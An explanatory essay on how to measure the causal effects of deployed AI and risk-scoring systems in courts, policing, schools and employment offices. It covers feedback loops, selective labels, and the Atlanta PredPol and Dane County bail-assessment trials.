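# Measuring the causal effects of deployed AI systems in public institutions

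## The causal question and why accuracy scores do not answer it

Public institutions use AI systems for a growing range of work. Many courts consult risk assessments, which are scores computed from records that estimate a person's likelihood of an outcome such as rearrest. Some police forces have directed their attention using predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved. School systems score students' risk of dropping out. Employment offices have tried software that ranks training programs for the unemployed, and ministries have begun to give staff language models that draft and summarize text.

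The causal effect of a deployed AI system is the difference between actual outcomes and what they would have been if the institution had carried on without it. Testing how well the software performs its task does not measure that difference. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, excludes tests against technical benchmarks from its scope and notes that there have been few impact evaluations of AI so far.

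Accuracy figures are much easier to find than evidence about outcomes. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy that developers report for tools predicting reoffending at 65–70%, and describes the evidence that deployed systems improve social outcomes as slim or inconsistent. Sometimes a tool's accuracy does not carry over to a new site. The developer of a widely used hospital model for sepsis reported strong performance, but outside researchers found that it missed 67% of the patients who had the condition. Evaluation is harder when a tool's predictions are accurate but outcomes still do not change.

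### From score to outcome

A score can affect outcomes through several steps. The software computes a number from the institution's records about a person. The institution usually turns that number into a category, for example by labeling everyone above a threshold "high risk". A staff member sees the label and makes a decision, which leads to an action such as detention, an hour of tutoring or a patrol. That action may or may not change the outcome. Raji and colleagues argue that the software can affect outcomes only through decisions. If a judge learns that a defendant's risk is 80% but makes the same decision she would have made anyway, the score has had no effect on the outcome.

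This limits how large the effect can be. For a yes-or-no decision, the system's average effect equals the share of cases in which it changes the decision, multiplied by the average effect of the changed decision in those cases. Suppose a score changes the judge's decision for 5 defendants in 100, and the new decision lowers those defendants' chance of missing a hearing by 10 percentage points. The rate of missed hearings across all 100 defendants then falls by 0.5 percentage points. The score's accuracy may influence both factors, but it does not determine either one.

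A Swiss trial shows that predictions can fail to change staff decisions. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a 2005 trial in which randomly selected caseworkers in employment offices got access to software that predicted how each jobseeker would fare after each available program. The trial covered 21 offices and 35,390 jobseekers, according to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*. The software sorted the programs into best, intermediate and worst for each person, and the organizers encouraged caseworkers to pick from the best group but left them free to choose. In both arms of the trial, 29% of jobseekers got a program from the best group. For nearly two-thirds of jobseekers in the software arm, the caseworker never analyzed the software's report. Better predictions would not have helped much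 if, as Behncke and colleagues suggest, caseworkers either ignored the system or trusted their own experience over anything a statistical tool could add.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, scores students in grades 5 to 8 on their chance of finishing high school on time. Counselors use the scores mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to attend to first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores sort students well, with nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduating on time against 70% of the high-risk group. The evidence that the system improves graduation is weaker. The paper's best estimate is that placing a student in a higher-risk category raised the chance of on-time graduation by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the data are compatible with a worthwhile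 gain and also with none. One explanation, which the paper offers as a conjecture, is that schools lacked the guidance and resources to give high-risk students effective help.

They also found that school and district data alone would have identified a group of students at least as suitable for help as the group identified by individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. In such cases, a counselor may learn little from an accurate individual score beyond what she already knew from the student's school.

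Risk and benefit are also different quantities. Most scores rank people by how badly they would do without help, but the people at highest risk may not be the ones who would gain most from help. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, argues that even a perfect forecast of unemployment risk may fail to produce the best assignment of jobseekers to programs, because placing the neediest first can conflict with placing people where a program does the most good. Prediction is enough to guide a decision when the effect of the action is already known. For example, a rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because everyone knows that umbrellas keep off rain. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what an extra hour with a counselor does for a fourteen-year-old at risk of dropping out.

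A poor accuracy score also doesn't prove that a system is useless. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, an earlier paper from largely the same group, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that a weak predictor could in principle improve outcomes, for instance by making decisions more consistent or by increasing oversight of staff.

### What an effect is

Statisticians define the effect of a system by comparing two outcomes for the same person or place. Y(1) is the outcome with the system, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the effect is

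Y(1) − Y(0).

If a defendant would miss her hearing under the court's old practice and would attend it once the judge has a risk assessment, the system has an effect on her. If she would attend either way, it has none. (Authors in this field also use the notation for the effect of a decision, such as detention itself, so it is worth checking which they mean.)

Once the judge has seen the score, nobody can observe how the same hearing would have gone without it. The counterfactual is this missing outcome, or what would have happened to the same people or places without the system. Because it can't be observed, evaluators estimate an average effect, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)], instead of individual effects. Every design for measuring a deployed system's effect is a way of finding other people or places whose outcomes can stand in for the missing ones.

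A study's estimand is the exact effect it sets out to measure, including whom the effect is on, what it is compared with, and over what period. Two studies of the same system can have different estimands and both be right. The 5% figure from Wisconsin comes from students just on either side of the line between two risk categories, so it measures the label's effect on students near that line, not how graduation rates would have differed if the state had never built the system.

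The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned the system, whether or not staff used it. This estimand matters particularly to agencies because it is the effect they get when they buy a license and cannot make staff log in. In the Swiss trial, it compares all the jobseekers whose caseworkers had access with all those whose caseworkers did not, including cases where the report was never opened. Limiting the comparison to opened reports would mix the effect of the software with caseworkers' reasons for opening them, which might include the difficulty of the case. The intention-to-treat effect can be much smaller than the effect of use. If staff open one report in three, and unopened reports have no effect, then an intention-to-treat effect of 2 points implies an average effect of 6 points in the cases where staff opened the report.

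Confounding occurs when something that influences who gets the system also influences the outcome. For example, Perdomo and colleagues found that the Wisconsin system was used most heavily in larger districts with below-average graduation rates and more students from marginalized backgrounds. Anyone who compared heavy users with light users would find lower graduation rates among the heavy users and might conclude that the software did harm. Adjusting for recorded differences, such as district income, helps only to the extent that the records include the confounding factors. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge who responds to a defendant's demeanor, which no database records.

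The standard definition also assumes no interference, meaning that the outcome for one person or place does not depend on whether another gets the system. Policing can violate this assumption because sending a patrol to one neighborhood takes it away from another. A deployed system can also alter the records that evaluators later use to measure its outcomes.

### Who adopts, and when

Agencies tend to adopt software when a problem is at its worst, when a new chief or minister wants to show a change of direction, or as part of a wider reform. Each of these circumstances can change outcomes even if the software has no effect.

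Suppose a police district records 120 crimes a month when it adopts a forecasting tool and 103 a month a year later, a drop of 17, or 14%. If 120 was a peak and crime would have fallen by 15 to 105 a month without the tool, then the tool's effect is 103 − 105, a reduction of two crimes a month, or about 2%.

Part of such a fall is often regression to the mean. Monthly counts fluctuate around a longer-run level, so an unusually high count is likely to be followed by a lower one. If a high count prompted the purchase, the count would probably have fallen afterwards even without the new software. A rising trend can instead hide a benefit. If crime would have risen from 120 to 130 without the tool but rose only to 126 with it, the before-and-after figure would be +5%, even though the tool cut crime by about 3%.

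Something like this second case may have happened in the US state of Georgia, which introduced a decision-support tool for staff in its employment offices. Behncke and colleagues report that the introduction coincided with a major recession and a surge in unemployment claims. A change of mainframe computers was also slowing simple administrative tasks, and the official who had championed the tool left the agency. Comparing unemployment before and after the tool's introduction would mistake the effect of the recession for an effect of the tool.

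Liu and colleagues note that where courts adopted risk assessments and jail populations fell, it is difficult to separate the tool's contribution from that of a broader movement to change how prosecutors work. Officials who want fewer people in jail are likely to adopt a tool for that purpose and to make other changes toward the same goal.

### The Atlanta pilot

Atlanta's police department made a before-and-after comparison when it began using PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime in small boxes on a map. In July 2013 it introduced the software in two of the city's policing zones to target burglary, car theft and robbery. The city's police chief and two academics reported the results in Turner, Brantingham and Mohler (2014), *Atlanta police chief highlights innovative use of PredPol’s predictive policing*. After 90 days, aggregate crime was down 8% and 9% in the two zones compared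 with the previous 90 days, while it had risen by 1% to 8% in the zones without the software. The department decided to extend the software to the whole city, citing these results, the science behind the method and its fit with daily operations.

The figures vary somewhat. PredPol's *Atlanta crime rate reduced by 19% with Predictive Policing* (2014) reports falls in crime of 7% and 9% in two zones, neither matching the 19% in its title. Crime rose by 4% to 9% in three of the other four zones and stayed flat in the fourth.

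The claim rests on more than a before-and-after figure, because the other zones went through the same summer under the same police chief. That comparison matters because the department was also changing in other ways. In its overview of 2010–2014, the Atlanta Police Department reports that in 2013 it reached its authorized strength of 2,000 officers, put 70 new patrol cars on the road and started a five-year strategic plan. It also lists PredPol alongside a center linking nearly 3,000 cameras. Comparing zones removes the effects of these changes to the extent that they affected every zone equally, but not if the pilot zones got more of the new officers or cameras.

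Crime in the city was also falling before the software came. The department's own totals were:

| Year | Total offenses | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 40,708 | |
| 2010 | 36,549 | −10.2% |
| 2011 | 36,241 | −0.8% |
| 2012 | 34,581 | −4.6% |
| 2013 | 33,045 | −4.4% |

The fall in 2013 is about the same as in 2012. This is weak evidence against the software, because it covered only two zones for most of the time it was in use that year. The earlier rows show that, without forecasting software, the annual change for the whole city ranged from less than 1% to more than 10%. A single zone normally varies more over a quarter than a whole city does over a year, so a fall of 8% or 9% in two zones is not clearly outside normal variation.

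*The ethical dangers and merits of predictive policing* (Kutnowski, 2017) describes the pilot areas as having the highest crime rates in the state. If the department picked zones where crime had recently jumped, some of the fall would have been expected anyway because of regression to the mean. This is less of a concern if crime there was chronically high. Any offenders who moved from the pilot zones into the others would also have widened the gap between them without reducing crime in the city.

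The Atlanta numbers are consistent either with PredPol having worked or with the two zones having had good results that quarter for other reasons. Kutnowski nevertheless concluded that they definitively showed PredPol's benefit. The software was then rolled out citywide, in November 2013 according to PredPol, which left no zones without it for a longer comparison. The department told a journalist, in reply to a public records request, that it stopped using the software in 2016 (Lipton, 2021, *Predictive policing software*).

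### Compared with what, and the effect of what

Before the pilot, Atlanta's police already planned their days with maps of crime hotspots and selected street-level intelligence. Y(0) in Atlanta is therefore policing guided by those maps and that intelligence, not random patrol. A good forecasting tool may improve very little on a good hotspot map. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that still reports the Atlanta figures, concedes that where place-based forecasting has worked, it is hard to isolate what the algorithm contributes "beyond a well-drawn pin map".

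Johnson and Zhang (2022) named this comparison in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* The bureaucratic counterfactual is the method an agency would use without the algorithm. They studied waiting lists for US housing vouchers and formulas for school funding, and found that the usual alternative is a set of manual rules, rather than the human judgment that critics and defenders of algorithms often assume. Officials choose which attributes earn priority, reduce them to categories such as income below a threshold, and rank the categories by hand. These rules have drawbacks too. In a courtroom, by contrast, the alternative may well be the judge's discretion. The same risk assessment could be better than one practice and worse than another, so an effect measured in one agency may not hold in the next. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* therefore recommends that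 evaluators document precisely what "business as usual" consists of before the system arrives, as it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

The AI side of the comparison needs to be defined with the same care, because institutions usually introduce an AI system together with other changes. Swiss caseworkers got the software, an hour's training and encouragement to follow its advice. Wisconsin supplied an online portal, a written guide and, later, on-site training. A court may receive a score along with a new rule requiring judges to give reasons for departing from it. Any change in outcomes is then the effect of the whole package. Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial of a data-driven advising protocol, according to Liu and colleagues. The trial is good evidence for the protocol, but it does not show how much of the gain came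 from the data and how much from the advising.

An agency deciding whether to keep the whole package may need to know only the package's overall effect, but one deciding whether to pay for the algorithm needs a narrower comparison, in which both groups get the same training, staff and rules and only one gets the score. In Atlanta, that would have meant giving the comparison zones the same patrol hours but having officers there use the department's old hotspot maps.

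## How a deployed system changes the data used to judge it

Even a fairer comparison in Atlanta would have needed crime counts, most of which come from the police, and the software directs where the police go. Courts and child-protection agencies have the same problem because their own staff produce many of the records an evaluator would use to judge their software.

A deployed system can distort the records used to judge it in three ways. It can steer the collection of data that its developers later use to retrain it. It can change the share of actual events that staff record, so the measured outcome changes even when behavior does not. And it can influence decisions, such as whether to jail a defendant, that determine whether anyone can observe the outcome.

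### Patrols, records and retraining

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output changes the data later used to retrain or evaluate it. Police record more crime where they patrol more. Software trained on those records forecasts more crime in those areas, commanders send more patrols there, and officers record still more crime.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit, made this idea widely known in 2016 with a simulation of Oakland, California. They applied the forecasting algorithm published by PredPol's developers to the city's 2010 drug crime records to forecast each day of 2011, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. For comparison, they used a national health survey and census data to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread across the city and roughly equal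 between races. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), written by Lum, reports that the forecasts pointed almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighborhoods, and that police who followed them would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. When the simulation added extra crimes found by officers at the targeted places, the algorithm selected those places even more often.

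No officer in Oakland patrolled by these forecasts, and The Markup (2021), a news organization, points out that the study did not use any predictions that PredPol had delivered to police. Critics also objected that people do not always use drugs at home and that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys measure it independently of the police. She also argued that the feedback loop does not depend on their map of drug users being right, since even representative records would become unrepresentative once officers followed the forecasts and added what they found. That seems correct, but it leaves open how unrepresentative the records would become.

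*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a very simple case, a precinct with one officer and two neighborhoods. An urn holds balls of two colors, one for each neighborhood, and the mix of colors represents the crime recorded so far. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighborhood and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same color, which makes her slightly more likely to visit that neighborhood the next day.

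If the two neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the officer should split her time equally between them in the long run. In the model, her long-run split is instead random, with a distribution that depends only on how many balls of each color the urn held at the start. If the urn started with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely.

If the crime rates differ, the result is worse. Write n for the number of balls and λ for the chance of finding a crime on a visit. The chance that the next ball added belongs to A is

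n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

Suppose the crime rates are 10% in neighborhood A and 11% in neighborhood B. Ensign and colleagues hold that police should visit each neighborhood in proportion to its crime, which gives A 10/21 of the visits, or 47.6%. If the urn starts with exactly that mix, A's share of the new balls is only 45.2%, because the officer visits A less often and also finds less crime on each visit. A's share keeps falling, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B.

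This extreme result occurs only when all the data come from patrols. Ensign and colleagues distinguish discovered incidents, which officers observe where the software has sent them, from reported incidents, which residents phone in wherever the officers are. They conclude that reported incidents weaken the loop but don't eliminate it. If the two kinds of incident have equal weight, their formula gives A 46.4% of the visits, close to the correct 47.6%, but the error grows with the gap in crime rates. When the Oakland neighborhood with the most recorded drug crime is paired with a randomly chosen one, its correct share is 61%, but the formula gives it about 66%, or 100% if only discovered incidents are counted.

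Police mostly discover drug possession themselves, while victims mostly report burglary and car theft, so a runaway feedback loop is a bigger danger for drug possession. The Oakland result does not directly apply to Atlanta's pilot because the pilot did not target drug crime.

Reports from the public have their own bias, however. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using each district's actual rate of reporting by victims. Even without patrols influencing the data, both of the forecasting models they tried predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom report.

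Ensign and colleagues also proposed correcting the data by discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit the area. If officers go to A on 90% of days, the department drops 90% of the incidents they discover there before retraining. In simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the true rates. But the correction assumes that discoveries and reports track true crime, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail where they do not.

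The urn model also holds crime rates constant and does not compare the software with the hotspot maps it would replace. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols, starting on January 1, 2019. Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighborhood they patrolled, so two officers together had a 75% chance. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two hotspot methods that map the density of past crimes, one using the last month of records and the other a year or more. They ran the simulation in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the data included reports from the public.

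Bias did not grow steadily, and it depended on the method:

| In how many of the eight settings | PredPol | Hotspots, last month | Hotspots, longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols became more unequal across neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| The gap in average police share between Black and White neighborhoods widened | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol was still the fairest of the three on average in most settings, because it started from a more even distribution. Its patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods when the simulation used only aggravated assaults, but toward White neighborhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Where racial gaps narrowed, patrols were moving away from the group that had received more of them at first, so a longer simulation might have shown the gaps reopening in the other direction.

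These results make it harder to choose what to compare the software with. Lum told Science News that she would prefer police to keep using pins on a map, because everyone can see what the data are. But hotspot maps also produced feedback loops in Baltimore, so an evaluator who compares software with maps is comparing two methods that both have this problem. The length of the study also affects which method looks better. On the first day, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in four of the eight settings, but by the last day the hotspot method with the longer history did so in six.

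Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete list of crimes, assumed that residents everywhere report at the same rate, and left out any effect of patrols on crime. A city therefore cannot use their simulation to learn whether either method prevents crime, which is the main reason to buy one.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Traffic forecasts can invalidate themselves too, since drivers avoid a road they expect to be jammed. Other predictions fulfill themselves. A school that gives up on a student because of a high dropout score may cause the student to drop out.

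Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, no matter how the predictions affect them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. High accuracy after deployment may therefore reflect harm that the predictions caused.

A deployed system can appear inaccurate because the help it prompted worked. Suppose an early-warning system flags 100 students who would all have dropped out, and tutoring keeps 40 of them in school. The records now contain 40 apparent false alarms. If the developers retrain the system on those records, it may rate similar students as low-risk, and the school may stop tutoring them. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) shows that evaluating two models on the combined outcomes of people who got help and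 people who did not can make the worse model look better. Leaving out everyone who got help creates a different bias, because institutions usually choose high-risk people to help.

Other reforms can also make the training data misleading. Liu and colleagues discuss "zombie predictions", which overestimate defendants' risk because the data predate changes such as new pretrial services.

### True outcomes and recorded outcomes

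Even without retraining, a deployed system can distort the data used to evaluate it. Suppose a police district has 1,000 crimes a year and police detect 40% of them, so they record 400. The district then adopts forecasting software. True crime falls by 10%, to 900, but better-placed patrols now detect 50% of it, so recorded crime rises by 12.5%, to 450.

The recorded figure is the number of true events multiplied by the share that staff record, and the software has changed both. In this example, recorded crime would fall only if that share stayed below 44.4%. The opposite error can occur if the software sends officers to places where they find little, because recorded crime may then fall while true crime stays the same.

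Random assignment does not fix this. If a city used a lottery to decide which of several otherwise identical districts got the software, the districts without it would still record 400 crimes each. The trial would correctly find that the software raised recorded crime by 50 per district, but a reader who took this for an effect on actual crime would think the software had increased crime when it had reduced it.

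Rearrest and repeat reports of child abuse have the same fault, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Outcome | True events | Share recorded | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in a district | 1,000 → 900 | 40% → 50% | 400 → 450 |
| New offenses, counted by rearrest | 300 → 270 | 30% → 40% | 90 → 108 |
| Renewed abuse, counted by repeat referral | 200 → 160 | 50% → 75% | 100 → 120 |

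A high risk score might lead a judge to release a defendant under electronic monitoring instead of without conditions. The monitoring may deter some offenses, but it also makes the rest easier to detect. Liu and colleagues add that closer surveillance can produce more violations of the release conditions. Jail lowers the number of rearrests because a jailed defendant cannot be rearrested on the street, so a tool that made judges jail more people would reduce rearrests even if its predictions were worthless.

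Child-protection agencies often decide which hotline calls to investigate. If a risk score prompts an investigation, a caseworker visits the home and may alert teachers and doctors, who then have more reason to call the hotline again. Repeat referrals can therefore rise even when the child is safer. If the agency screens out a call and the abuse continues unseen, the absence of a second call looks like success. Where the score counts earlier referrals as a sign of risk, the extra calls that distort the outcome data will also raise the family's next score, creating a feedback loop.

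The distortion is larger when the record relies more on staff being present. Patrol levels should have little effect on homicide counts but a large effect on drug arrests. Reports from residents fall in between, since people may report more, or less, when they see more police. Semsar and colleagues note that officers may be more vigilant in an area marked as high-risk, so two areas with equal patrols could still have different detection rates.

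### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether he would have come to court. Selective labels are outcomes that are seen only for people who received one decision, such as release. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the observed outcome as

Y = D × Y*,

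where Y* is 1 if the person would miss court or be rearrested after release, and D is 1 if the judge releases the person and 0 otherwise. A recorded zero can mean that a released defendant behaved well or that the judge never released him. The same problem affects loans, medical tests, tax audits and child-abuse hotlines, where an agency sees the result of an investigation only if it investigates.

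Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical records. She releases 60, of whom 12 miss a hearing, and jails the other 40. If she had released everyone, between 12 and 52 would have missed a hearing. If she chose whom to jail for reasons unrelated to risk, the best estimate is 20, because the jailed defendants would have missed hearings at the same 20% rate as those she released. If she jailed them because she noticed something worrying about them in court, the true number could be much higher.

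Rambachan and colleagues narrow such ranges with additional information, such as a related outcome observed for everyone, but the remaining uncertainty can still matter. When they ignored unrecorded information in loan data from an Australian bank, a credit score looked more accurate for higher-income applicants, but enough of that information could have erased the difference. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people whom every judge would jail never appear in the labeled data, so statistical corrections also fail for them.

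Selective labels can also distort before-and-after comparisons. If a new risk score leads judges to release only the safest defendants, the rate of missed hearings among released people will fall even if no one's behavior changes. An evaluator can avoid this particular mistake by dividing missed hearings by all defendants, jailed or not, and reporting the jailing rate alongside the result.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between bail judges to address part of the problem. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of those released miss court or commit a new crime. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, with 14 such failures. Outcomes are on record for all 90 defendants the lenient judge released,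 so the researchers can use the algorithm to select the 10 with the highest predicted risk for jail. If 6 of those 10 were among the failures, the other 80 account for 12. The algorithm would then match the strict judge's release rate with 12 failures instead of 14, and the researchers would not have to guess any outcome.

This comparison can evaluate only rules that jail more people than the lenient judge did. Evaluating a rule that frees people whom judges jailed requires estimating what those people would have done if released. The study's best-known results depend on such estimates because they involve releasing some defendants whom the judges jailed. In one simulation, following the algorithm's ranking would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every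 category of crime, including violent crime, which partly answers the worry that judges were pursuing goals the algorithm ignored.

The simulation estimates the effect of replacing judges' choices with the algorithm's ranking while everything else stays the same. Courts that adopt a risk assessment normally show the score to a judge instead, and she may disregard it, as the Swiss caseworkers often did with their software's reports. A judge might also follow the score for some kinds of defendant and override it for others, which would change both the crime reduction and the effect on racial disparities. The simulation is good evidence that judges' decisions could be improved, but it does not measure how much of that improvement a court would get by installing the tool.

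### Getting cleaner outcomes

The most direct remedy for contaminated outcome data is to use data recorded by another body. Evaluators of a child-protection tool can look at hospital records of injuries, and evaluators of police patrols can look at ambulance calls or insurance claims. These sources have gaps, since most neglect never leads to a hospital visit. Serious injuries are also rare, so a study may lack the statistical power to detect an effect. Nor are the records always independent of the agency being evaluated, since a caseworker who takes a child to a doctor may create the hospital record that the evaluator later counts as harm.

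Victim surveys ask a sample of residents whether they have suffered a crime, whether or not they told the police. Changes in detection and reporting therefore don't affect the results, but the surveys need very large samples. If burglars hit 2% of households a year and the software cuts that by a tenth, to 1.8%, a study needs more than 70,000 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few police districts have that many. Victim surveys also miss drug possession, so Lum and Isaac needed a survey of drug users. That survey could not show directly who used drugs on which Oakland street.

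Silent deployment means running a system and recording its output without showing it to staff, as in tests in Kent, England. Because nobody acts on the scores, they cannot alter outcomes, so an agency can check the system's accuracy on its own cases before relying on it. The agency can also count how often the system disagrees with staff, which gives a rough idea of how many decisions it could change. Silent deployment cannot measure the system's effect on outcomes, because a hidden system has none. It also does not remove selective labels, because judges still jail people as usual.

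An agency already using a system can hold out some cases at random. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes setting aside some people whose care the score does not guide, and retraining the model on them. A larger holdout set gives a better updated model but leaves more people without whatever benefit the score brings, and the paper provides a method for choosing the size. Chen and colleagues observe that pausing a service for everyone instead can be hard to arrange, because the agency may have to furlough the team that runs it. They also show how to reweight data from people who received the service to partly make up for a small control group.

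If staff handle the held-out cases without the score, the holdout group also shows what would have happened without the system. But judges would still jail some held-out defendants, and how they would have behaved if released would remain unknown. In policing, held-out districts would keep their usual patrols and 40% detection rate, so the department would need a survey or another organization's records to compare them fairly with districts where patrols follow the software.

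## Randomized trials of risk scores for judges

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial of a risk assessment for bail hearings from mid-2017 to December 2019. The court gave the judge the score in about half of the hearings, chosen at random, and withheld it in the rest. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab designed the trial with county officials. The score shifted some bail decisions, but the lab found no significant change in missed court hearings, new arrests or time in jail.

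### How the trial worked

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) combines nine facts about an arrested person: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, three kinds of earlier conviction, recent and older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It leaves out race and sex. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each county then uses a separate formula, adapted to its own laws and policies, to turn the scores and flag into a recommendation on bail and supervision, which the judge is free to ignore.

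In the trial described by Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes per person. The judge chose between a signature bond, which releases a person on a promise to return, and cash bail, which releases a person only after a deposit. A clerk numbered the cases in sequence. In even-numbered cases, the judge and both lawyers got a printout of the PSA and the recommendation, while in odd-numbered cases the software blocked printing. Everyone in the courtroom could see the number, so anyone could notice a mistake, and no official could think of a way to manipulate the assignment.

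Dane County generated 9,574 assessments over the whole period, according to its *Quarterly Report to the Pretrial Subcommittee*. Greiner and colleagues analyzed 2,262 arrests from the first year. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) kept only each person's first hearing, which left 1,891 cases. They treat the decisions as those of a single judge, which is nearly accurate because one court commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings.

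### The first year

The counts that Imai and colleagues published give the following intention-to-treat effects, with 95% confidence intervals from the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 (−3.5 to 4.3) |
| Missed a hearing | 29.3% | 29.7% | +0.5 (−3.6 to 4.6) |
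| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to 3.4) |
| New arrest for violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% | +1.1 (−1.0 to 3.2) |

Selective labels do not bias these comparisons, because they count everyone in each group, including people who stayed in jail. The same counts give these changes in the use of cash bail by sex and race:

| Group | Change in cash bail with the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
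| Women | −4.7 (−12.4 to 2.9) |
| Men | +1.9 (−2.7 to 6.4) |
| White men | +2.4 (−3.7 to 8.6) |
| Non-white men | +1.2 (−5.4 to 7.8) |

The average effect on cash bail was near zero because changes in opposite directions almost canceled out. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the software's recommendations, which it computed in every case, whether or not he saw them. The judge agreed with 69.9% of the recommendations when he could not see them and 75.5% when he could, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Where the software recommended cash bail, he imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% when he saw it. Where it recommended a signature bond, he imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11% when he saw it.

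### Who got the changed decisions

Setting more cash bail for some people and less for others could be an improvement or a mistake, depending on how those people would have behaved. Imai and colleagues therefore divide people into principal strata, groups defined by what a person would do under each possible decision.

In their notation, Y(1) is a person's outcome under the harsher decision and Y(0) the outcome under release, with 1 meaning a new offense or a missed hearing. The number in parentheses now stands for the judge's decision, not for the presence of the system. There are three strata:

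| Stratum | Released, Y(0) | Harsher decision, Y(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Preventable | 1 | 0 |
| Risky | 1 | 1 |

Safe people would not offend whatever the judge decided, and risky people would offend either way. The judge's decision changes the outcome only for preventable people.

Let D(1) be the judge's decision with the score and D(0) the decision without it, where 1 means cash bail and 0 means a signature bond. The average principal causal effect is

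E[D(1) − D(0) | stratum],

the change in the rate of cash bail that the score causes among people in one stratum. A helpful score should raise the rate for preventable people and lower it for safe people. For risky people the best direction is less clear, because bail would not stop the offense but would still impose costs.

Nobody can tell which stratum a person belongs to, so estimating these effects requires assumptions. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable. Imai and colleagues also assume that the score affects a person's behavior only through the bail decision, that harsher bail never causes an offense, and that seeing the score in one case does not change the judge's decision in another. These assumptions are enough to determine only whether each effect is positive or negative.

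Estimating its size requires a stronger assumption, unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics and the same access to the score, the judge's decision is unrelated to how those people would behave. This is doubtful because the judge also read a police account of the incident and often heard about the person's job and family. Imai and colleagues tested how their results would change if unrecorded information influenced both the decision and the risk. The results were largely the same, though the estimates for women became much less certain.

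An invented example shows the calculation for 1,000 people with two kinds of record:

| | Short record | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 400 |
| Offend after a signature bond | 10% | 55% |
| Offend after cash bail | 5% | 40% |
| Safe | 540 | 180 |
| Preventable | 30 | 60 |
| Risky | 30 | 160 |
| Change in cash bail with the score | −12 points | +12 points |

Under unconfoundedness, people with long records who got cash bail are comparable to those who got signature bonds. If 40% offend even after cash bail, 40% are risky. If 55% offend after a signature bond, another 15% are preventable cases and the remaining 45% are safe.

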